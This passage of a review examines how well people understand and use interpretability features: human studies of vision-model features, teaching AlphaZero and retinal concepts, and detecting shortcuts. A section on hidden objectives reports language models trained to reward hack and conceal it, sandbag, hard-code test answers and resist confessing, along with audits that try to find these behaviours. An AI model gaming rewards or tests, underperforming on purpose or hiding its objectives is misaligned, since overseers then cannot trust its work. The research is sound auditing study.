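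Colin and colleagues treat a score of 50 as chance, but random clicking does not always average 50. In this example, the 80% of random clicks that land below the average would have a mean score of 25, and the other 20% would have a mean score of 75, so the overall mean would be 35. This lower baseline probably doesn't explain why some models did better, because random clicking scores lowest on features with small active areas, and people understood those features best.

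A more serious possibility is that people simply clicked on the main object. The instructions warned that the feature might be something else, but anyone who ignored the warning would still do well on features that respond to the main object. A control group that clicked without seeing an explanation would show how many points people can score this way.

The team measured the descriptions' plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how closely a description matches the parts of the photographs where the feature is most active, measured with a version of CLIP. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 for descriptions paired with the wrong features. Agreement is how similarly different people describe the same feature.

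| Model | "Where" score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of about the same size on all three measures of understanding. The size of its lead is less certain because the heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image, and any attribution method can be wrong about where a feature is active. When the team scored the same clicks with another method's heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. Its lead over DINOv2 was more robust, falling from 15 points to 9.

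The choice of sparse autoencoder seems to matter less. When the team trained a second autoencoder from a different random seed, between 50% and 84% of each model's features reappeared. Counting only those features changed each model's "where" score by at most 3.3 points.

### Confidence and accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest "where" score and the lowest agreement. Its lead in confidence over ViT-B was only 0.07 on a five-point scale, which is too small to show that people were especially overconfident about DINOv2. Average confidence varied by only 0.3 points across the six models, while the "where" scores varied by 15. A developer with only the confidence ratings would not have noticed that DINOv2's features were much harder to locate than ViT-B's.

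Confidence also correlated only weakly with the quality of the descriptions, at 0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement. Some features got confident descriptions that were wrong, and these features are the most likely to mislead an operator, who has little reason to check an explanation that seems obvious.

Confidence can be informative. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people were more accurate and more confident with real photographs than with generated images. Researchers can therefore collect confidence ratings, but they need accuracy scores to interpret them.

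### What predicted understanding

People understood a model's features better when they were active in small, concentrated areas. Across the six models, concentration had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the "where" score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A concentrated feature gives people something definite to look at, such as an animal's eye, but when a feature is scattered, people have to guess what its parts have in common.

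Some of this link could come from the scoring. Colin and colleagues measured concentration on the same kind of heatmap they used to score the clicks. They also judged plausibility on small crops around the points of highest activation, which represent scattered features poorly. Agreement depends only on what people wrote, so its correlation of 0.82 is the best evidence of a real effect, but it is barely statistically significant.

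The other predictor was whether a model groups things in the same broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. On one set of human similarity judgements, the correlations with all three measures were about 0.85. On a second set, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Neither agreement with people about fine visual detail nor attention to the same parts of an image predicted understanding.

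Colin and colleagues also found no significant link with performance at classifying images, outlining the objects in them, or working out which parts belong to the same object. Their conclusion that a model's capability and the interpretability of its features are unrelated is too strong for a study of six models. With so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant, so even the correlation of −0.77 between outlining objects and plausibility was not. The data neither establish nor rule out a trade-off between capability and interpretability.

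The sample is also too small to separate the two predictors, since the models with concentrated features may be the same ones that group things as people do. DINOv3's training encourages local features, and its "where" score was almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's, which hints that locality matters, but the two models differ in other ways too. Testing the cause would require training copies of one model that differ only in how strongly the training encourages local features. Nearly all the models were similar in size, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

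### Smaller tests, and who took them

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding task. Participants saw five bird photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then predicted the activation of every square in ten new photographs. The study covered only two features, "branches" and "water", and still took participants 25 minutes on average.

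Most people named both features correctly, but their predictions were only moderately accurate. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect. People who can name a feature may still not know how strongly it will respond to a thin twig or a patch of mud.

Even these scores are probably too high. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded five of the 21 people they recruited because their answers for both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Some of those five may not have understood the features. The scores also give only limited support to replacing people with a language model. The model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 across 14 photographs, but with so few photographs the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

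*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test for features of language models that doesn't need labels. A second language model reads five passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A high score means that the passages that activate the feature have something in common that the second model can recognise. People would have to take the same test to show whether they can recognise it too.

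*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests the labels themselves by having three people each read the labels of 50 features and choose which of two texts with similar meanings would activate each feature. People chose correctly more often with labels from the paper's own method than with labels from the other methods tested. Using similar texts is a good choice because an overly broad label such as "legal contract" fits both a lease and a sales contract, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. But three people are too few to show how much readers differ.

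None of these experiments tested domain experts on features from their own field. Most used members of the public, and the experts in the study by Borowski and colleagues were experts on neural networks. That study's finding that expertise made no difference therefore may not apply to X-rays. A radiologist might recognise a pattern that the public can't see, or might mistake a feature that responds to something else for a sign of a familiar disease.

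### A protocol

A developer could run the following test on features from the chest X-ray model. It measures whether radiologists can predict the features. Measuring whether they make better decisions requires a separate test.

1. Recruit 60 radiologists and assign half of them at random to a control group.
2. Draw 100 features at random from those that ablation has shown to affect the model's output.
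3. For each feature, show the main group its label and nine X-rays that strongly activate it. Show the control group nine X-rays from the middle of the ranking, without the label. Leave out X-rays that hardly activate the feature, so that nobody can use them to eliminate an answer.
4. Show two new X-rays, only one of which activates the feature, and have the radiologist choose that one and rate their confidence. Include weak activations as well as strong ones. Choose inactive X-rays that look similar to the active ones, including some that seem to fit the label.
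5. Give each person 40 scored trials, after some practice and with five obvious trials mixed in to check attention. Fix the rules for excluding people in advance, and never exclude anyone for misunderstanding a feature.

The number of features to test depends on whether the developer wants to judge the whole model or each label. Colin and colleagues found in a pilot that testing more features made a model's average score more reliable than testing a few features repeatedly. Their figures imply that scores vary between features by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of features would give an average over 100 features a standard error of about 0.01. But a radiologist relies on one label at a time, so each label needs several answers. If each group has 30 people who complete 40 trials each, every one of the 100 features gets 12 answers per group. Fifteen radiologists per group could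 test 50 features with the same number of answers for each.

The pass mark should depend on the control group's score. If people know the answer on some trials and otherwise do as well as the control group:

share of trials on which people know the answer = (main score − control score)/(1 − control score)

If the main group scores 80% and the control group 60%, people in the main group know the answer on only half the trials. If the main group scores 90%, they know it on three quarters, which is a more reasonable minimum for labels that radiologists will rely on.

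A single feature needs a strict pass mark too. Suppose a label tells people nothing, so that each answer has a 60% chance of being right. About 8% of such labels would still pass if the pass mark were 10 right answers out of 12, but only about 2% would if it were 11. The stricter mark would also fail about a third of the labels that really let people answer correctly 90% of the time, so the developer should test near misses again with new radiologists and new X-rays.

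The wrong answers can help her decide what to fix. If most radiologists choose the same wrong X-ray, they probably understand the label the same way but the label is inaccurate, so she should rewrite it. If they are evenly split, the label may be too vague, or they may be unable to see the pattern it describes. If they are wrong and confident, she should keep the label off their screens until a new version passes the test.

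## Teaching people features they have no word for

Sometimes a label fails because no existing word fits the feature. Suppose ablation shows that the chest X-ray model relies on a feature, and at every hospital the developer tries, that feature predicts which patients will get worse. Radiologists can't say what the X-rays that activate it have in common, so rewriting the label won't help. The developer can invent a word for the feature, teach people to recognise it from examples, or look for something measurable that correlates with it and teach them that instead.

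### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models divide up the world differently, so each has concepts the other lacks. It recommends inventing words that both can use. A good new word would be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. People could also combine it with ordinary language, for example by asking a model for a short answer that has the property the word names.

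Hewitt and colleagues also think familiar labels encourage people to see what they expect. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose activation roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt's group would mark the word "sentiment" to show that it means the machine's version, which probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can describe any new idea with a longer phrase using existing ones. Without a word like "house", talking would be very cumbersome, and people couldn't build words like "houseboat" from it. This is a good reason to shorten a description that people already understand, but the radiologists have no description to shorten. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and they expect new words to work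 best for concepts just beyond what the learner already knows.

Other critics expect the gap to close by itself as models improve. The reply is that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that models which outperform people will use ideas people don't have yet. Others would prefer a complete map of a model's circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is practical for large models, and point out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't properly understand it. This is evidence that a map isn't enough, though it doesn't show that new words would work better.

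Their experiments show that a model can learn new words. They added words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, and trained only the numbers that represent each new word, so the model behaved as before when the word was absent. One new word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

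That word taught a human idea to a model, and only one experiment went the other way. In it, researchers trained a word to stand for answers that Gemma itself rated highly. Gemma gave its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when prompted for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when prompted for "extremely not" good ones. The researchers noticed that, in a pair of answers about tiramisu, the first was effusive and the second was a refusal. But they didn't test whether people who knew the word could predict Gemma's ratings, so there is no evidence yet that people can learn what such a word means.

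### Chess concepts without names

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught chess concepts to four grandmasters using examples instead of words. They extracted the concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and now plays better than any person.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. From any position, the search produces one sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. If some idea motivates the preferred plan, the positions along that sequence should contain more of it. Let *h*⁺ₜ be the network's activations at step *t* of the preferred sequence and *h*⁻ₜ its activations at the same step of a rejected one. Leaving aside the trivial answer of all zeros, the method finds the direction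 *v* with

the smallest |*v*₁| + … + |*v*ₙ| such that *v* · *h*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *h*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Keeping the sum small limits the direction to a few activations. Suppose a network has two activations. Their values are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred sequence, and (1, 1) and then (1, 3) along the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) qualifies because it gives the preferred sequence a higher value at both steps (3 against 1, then 4 against 1). The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where it gives 2 for the preferred sequence and 3 for the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

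Many of the resulting directions represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the team filtered them. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program preferred different moves. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to a much earlier version, which rarely chose the right move in positions that called for the concept. They trained this version on some of the concept's positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

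The last filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if its direction was easier to rebuild from the network's activations on AlphaZero's games than from its activations on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty filter can only compare a concept with what people have played, so it may let through an idea that grandmasters know but consider too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues also say that a new concept may be an unfamiliar use of familiar principles. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, which weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the grandmaster who saw this puzzle chose a more natural bishop move and called another plan from the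 same concept "not natural".

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists four participants: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

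| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% after it. The fourth grandmaster's published gain of 6 percentage points fits a score of 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15. The group improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. If the teaching had no effect and each of the ten changed scores was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about 5% of the time.

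Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error is too small to fit the counts. Eight rises, three ties and two falls, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may well be real, but it is much less certain than reported, at less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random positions, unlike the experiment with the student version of AlphaZero. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the grandmasters may have learned to expect surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, but think top players are less susceptible because they already look for such moves. That is reasonable, although these players missed three-quarters of the puzzles at first.

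After the teaching, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. The preprint suggests that they fell back on strategies they knew better. An operator could likewise recognise a new feature but not act on it.

### Sex in retinal photographs

Another option is to look for differences that people can measure. Ophthalmologists can't normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but in 2018 a neural network scored 0.97 at this, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* later reported a model that came close, with 0.93.

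Researchers first tried to find out which part of the photograph mattered. On photographs from another clinic, the later model correctly classified 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. This suggests that the model relies on the fovea. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a different study suggested that the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was important. Neither study identified what an ophthalmologist should look for in these regions.

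In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to recognise sex from retinal photographs. They studied visualisations of what the network responded to and hypothesised 14 differences between male and female retinas. Nine of these appeared in an independent set of photographs, and five of the nine appeared again in another new set. For example, male eyes had more branches in their blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc.

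The team then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they did no better than chance, or than 31 people without any expertise. Afterwards, their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations. That is a very large effect, but it doesn't show how accurate they became. If the standard deviation were 4 percentage points, for instance, the gain would be 10 or 11 points. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because they were still at chance after years of looking at retinas.

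People can learn the five differences between eyes that Delavari and colleagues found, but the network may not use them, so the study hasn't fully explained its predictions. Someone could test this by lightening or darkening the area around the optic disc and checking whether the network's prediction changes. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a later study of people from Kumejima in Japan, still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

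### Race in X-rays

The same approach has been much harder to apply to race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) showed that neural networks could recognise patients' racial identity from medical images, including X-rays. The researchers looked for the cue the networks were using but couldn't find it. Differences in disease didn't explain the result, and the networks still performed well when the researchers limited them to one part of the body or filtered out fine or coarse detail.

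Delavari and colleagues could start from visible differences they knew how to measure. Without a candidate cue, nobody can form a hypothesis to test in new X-rays. A developer could still try to teach the feature by example, as with the grandmasters, but hospitals have little reason to teach it to radiologists. They need to identify the cue to find out whether a diagnostic model uses race as a shortcut.

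### Rediscoveries, hypotheses and findings

Scientists hope to learn from models of proteins and DNA in the same way. A protein language model trains on sequences of amino acids, much as an ordinary language model trains on text. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) used SAEs to extract up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated with known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025), from MIT, also applied SAEs to protein models. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* reports that the MIT researchers could recover information about a protein's family and functions from a single sequence.

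These are mostly rediscoveries, since biologists already had the concepts. Similarly, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in a chess program trained without human games. A rediscovery is a useful check on the method, but the label still needs testing. For example, researchers had linked one feature of Evo 2, a model of DNA, to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* tested the feature on a wider set of genomes and found that it picked out prophages cleanly in some but was noisy in others.

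Bonnie Berger, who led the MIT study, told MIT News that such features could also reveal new biology. But a feature that matches nothing known might instead be an artefact of the sparse autoencoder or the data.

Goodfire's 2026 paper *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* got as far as proposing a testable hypothesis. It examined Pleiades, a model of human DNA built by Prima Mente, and a classifier that uses Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Using an SAE and gradients, it found nine features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance, all strongly correlated with fragment length. Researchers already used fragment length to study cancer but hadn't explored it systematically for Alzheimer's.

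Goodfire then built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates using data from 81 people. On 25 people from a separate study, it scored 0.78, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier based on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that Goodfire had expected to matter most, scored 0.55. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected. The word "Identify" in its title is therefore too strong, and larger studies are needed to test whether the link is real.

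The retinal differences are closer to being confirmed, because five of them appeared in two further sets of photographs. Neither project needed a new word, though, because people already understood vessel branching and fragment length. The models only gave them a reason to measure them. This supports the objection that existing vocabulary is often enough. The chess study is a better example for Hewitt and colleagues, since its researchers said they couldn't label the concepts without oversimplifying them.

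### A learned concept or memorised examples

The best evidence that people can learn such features comes from 30 learners, four grandmasters and 26 ophthalmologists. In both studies, the researchers discarded most of their candidate features before teaching anyone. The learners could already see the relevant parts, such as pieces on a board or blood vessels in an eye, so they only had to learn how to interpret them. Each test question also had a definite answer, either AlphaZero's move or the patient's recorded sex. The developer should look for the same conditions before trying to teach the unnamed X-ray feature.

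She could call the feature "F17", which doesn't suggest a meaning, and show 30 radiologists 20 X-rays that activate it and 20 similar ones that don't. Another 30 radiologists would study 40 random X-rays, also marked to show which ones activate the feature. Both groups would then judge X-rays of three kinds. The first group's scores might follow any of these patterns, where 50% is guessing:

| X-rays in the test | Memorised the examples | Learned a local cue | Learned the feature |
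|---|---|---|---|
| The ones they studied | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| New ones from the same hospital | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| New ones from another hospital | 50% | 50% | 85% |

The scanner's marker could be a local cue if it happened to appear on most of the first hospital's X-rays that activate F17. Only the third row distinguishes the marker from the feature. The grandmasters' second test used new puzzles, so they couldn't have passed it by remembering positions, but a general preference for surprising moves could have helped them with any of the concepts. The radiologists who studied random X-rays are a control for that kind of general improvement. If they also score 85% at the second hospital, choosing the examples carefully had no added benefit.

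For F17 to be a concept, people who learn it must agree with each other as well as score highly individually. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster a different set of concepts, so their results can't show whether two people who had learned the same concept would agree. The developer can test this by teaching F17 to two groups, using different examples for each, and asking both about the same new X-rays. If the groups agree with each other but not with the model, they have learned a shared concept other than F17. If they also agree with the model, she can have one participant teach F17 to a colleague using X-rays the participant chooses, and then test the colleague.

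## Judging whether the model learned the intended regularity

People who understand a model's features must still decide whether it learned what its designers intended. The developer of the chest X-ray model may already have attribution maps, labelled features, ablation results and scores from other hospitals. Explanations suggest what the model uses, and behavioural tests measure how its outputs change when its inputs change. The weight each deserves depends on how often it detects real shortcuts and how often it gives false alarms.

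### Combining the evidence

Suppose that experience with similar models leads the developer to put the chance of a shortcut at 30%. An auditor then studies the model's maps and features, using methods that find 60% of shortcuts and raise a false alarm for 10% of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have a shortcut and the audit misses 120 of them. It also clears 630 of the 700 sound ones. If the auditor finds nothing:

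chance of a shortcut = 120/(120 + 630) = 16%

The audit has halved the risk, but a 16% chance that the model is flawed is still high for a hospital. The auditor may have seen only part of the computation, which is Nanda's worry. An alarm isn't conclusive either, because 70 of the 250 models the audit flagged (28%) would be sound.

The developer could instead run a decorrelated test, on data where a suspected shortcut no longer goes with the disease, such as the second hospital's X-rays for the scanner's marker. Suppose this test catches 95% of models that use the marker and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. If the model passes:

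chance that it uses the marker = 15/(15 + 665) = 2%

This is much better evidence, but the initial 30% now has to be the chance that the model uses the marker. Passing says almost nothing about a shortcut that nobody has named. Suppose that of the 300 faulty models, 200 use the marker and 100 use something nobody has thought of:

| Models that remain | Use the marker | Use an unnamed shortcut | Sound | Share with a shortcut |
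|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 100 | 700 | 30% |
| After the marker test | 10 | 95 | 665 | 14% |
| After the marker test and an audit that finds 60% of unnamed shortcuts | 4 | 38 | 599 | 7% |
| After the marker test and an audit that finds 10% of unnamed shortcuts | 4 | 86 | 599 | 13% |

In the last two rows, the audit finds 60% of the models that use the marker, and its errors are independent of the test's. In practice, both might well miss a model that uses the marker only slightly.

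Once the model has passed the marker test, nearly all the remaining risk comes from unnamed shortcuts. An audit that finds 60% of them halves that risk, but one that finds only 10% detects shortcuts no more often than it raises false alarms. To estimate the actual detection rate, researchers plant a shortcut in a model and see whether people or methods can find it.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They created a shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class, which for the hands was children before puberty. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the same alteration to pictures that the model had put in other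 classes. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of its answers switched to the altered class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three alterations.

The researchers scored how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for models that relied on it, but the same methods also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal models, which ignored it. Clark and colleagues later found much the same with watermarks. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

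An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only pictures without it. On such pictures, the maps from shortcut and normal models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the tag. The lower scores mean that the maps differed, but a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. A similarity of 0.35 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two normal models would be.

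TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they supplied only medical concepts, they found no significant difference in scores between shortcut models and normal models.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some people received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

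| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Without the warning, people who saw maps or TCAV scores rated it 3, compared with 4 for the normal model, so they may have noticed that something was wrong. But 3 is a neutral rating and would probably not stop a release.

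*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part. It proposes a measure that works for every kind of explanation, and argues that some kinds may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Even if a measure can tell two sets of explanations apart, somebody still has to work out from them what the shortcut is.

### Comparing a model with normal ones

To find out how much normal models differ from each other, Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. They compared these with 24 abnormal versions. For each version, they computed visualisations of 50 pictures and an anomaly score:

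anomaly score = average distance from the normal models' visualisations / average distance between the normal models' own visualisations

A method detected an abnormal model if it gave that model a higher score than all 12 normal models. Ten of the abnormal models were trained in unusual ways that mostly lowered their ordinary accuracy, such as on very noisy pictures. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had a backdoor, which makes a model give wrong answers when a certain pattern appears. Four were trained on pictures with the number of the correct category printed in the corner, three were trained without any pictures from one of the categories, and one was trained on pictures with blurred faces.

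| Method | Obvious anomalies detected (of 10) | Subtle anomalies detected (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 10 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 4 |

A caricature is a generated picture that exaggerates what one layer responds to in the original picture. No method detected the blurred faces or the missing categories. Integrated gradients detected all four models with the printed numbers but only one of the six backdoors. Caricatures detected all six backdoors but only one of the four models with the printed numbers.

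A thirteenth normal model would score higher than the other 12 about 8% of the time by chance. If an audit had this false alarm rate and found 29% to 50% of shortcuts, as these methods did with subtle anomalies, finding nothing would lower a 30% risk that the model had learned a shortcut only to between 19% and 25%. The 60% in the invented example was therefore optimistic.

A high anomaly score doesn't show what is wrong with a model. Denain and Steinhardt tested whether the scores of individual pictures could identify those on which a model behaved unusually. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all four attribution methods scored at least 0.94 for backdoors. But for the model trained on pictures that all had a number on them, integrated gradients scored only 0.42, even though it had detected that the model was abnormal.

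An auditor rarely has 12 models that are known to be normal. The developer could train more copies, but if every scanner in the training data prints a marker on the sickest patients' X-rays, all the copies could learn to use that marker. The shortcut would then look normal in the comparison.

### Hidden objectives in language models

An intended regularity is harder to state for a language model. Its designers want helpful and honest answers, but some of its training rewards whatever a scoring system rates highly. A model is reward hacking when it learns to get high scores without doing what they were meant to reward. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do this and to conceal it, then had four teams audit it without telling them its objective. Three teams found it. With so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to almost 100%, and an audit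 of one faulty model can't give a rate of false alarms.

The result comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which also cites a less successful audit from the same year. Auditors who could see only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the ones that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They implanted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the versions not to confess. The behaviours included inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was told that each model had an implanted behaviour. It could make ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

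The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue outside the usual conversation format. Tools that read or changed activations helped less. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models trained more robustly against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

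SAEs gave little benefit overall, although they helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features about regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with the tool that wrote varied openings.

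A feature can relate directly to a fault and still not help an auditor find it. One model hid its failure to solve impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder extracted a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

The developer can't use these rates directly in the calculation. Every model in the benchmark had an implanted behaviour, so nobody measured false alarms, and an auditor that always listed the same ten common faults would sometimes succeed. Narrow training to implant a behaviour also tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, which may make implanted behaviours easier to find than those that emerge on their own. However, a more capable auditor might make better use of the tools.

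### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

Explanations have worked better for repairing models that have learned a shortcut. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession, and no test on similar data would show which it had learned.

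Their method, SHIFT, has three steps:

1. Use gradients to estimate which SAE features affect the classifier's answers most.
2. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.

The first step produced 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as features that promote words associated with women, and removed them. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

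| Classifier | Correct about profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was mostly detecting gender. After the removal, its answers had little to do with gender, and retraining brought its performance close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Human judgement was about as good as labels for choosing the features. When Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to select the 55 features with the largest effect on gender prediction, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst-performing group was lower. They couldn't repeat the procedure with neurons, because almost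 none were understandable enough to judge.

This is good evidence that people can use features to change what a model relies on, but weaker evidence that they can find an unknown shortcut, because the researchers planted the shortcut themselves and knew it was gender. SHIFT doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, but the user study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that this knowledge matters a great deal. Gender is also easy to recognise in a feature's examples. A radiologist who looked at features for image contrast might not realise that one of them identified the hospital.

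Later versions are even less like a search for an unknown shortcut. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) repeated SHIFT on Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma 2 2B, with a language model replacing the human judge. Removing the selected features improved the biased classifiers on both models. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained SAEs specifically for the subject and raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without human judgement. Both papers used gender labels to help select features, but an auditor would have no such labels for a shortcut that nobody had named. Chanin's criticism of ablation-based benchmarks also applies to scores of this kind, though not to the accuracies in the table.

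### SAEs against simpler methods

In the SHIFT experiment, a method that used named concepts instead of an SAE reached 83.3% accuracy for profession and 67.7% for the worst group. SAEs did better in that experiment, but they have mostly done worse in broader comparisons.

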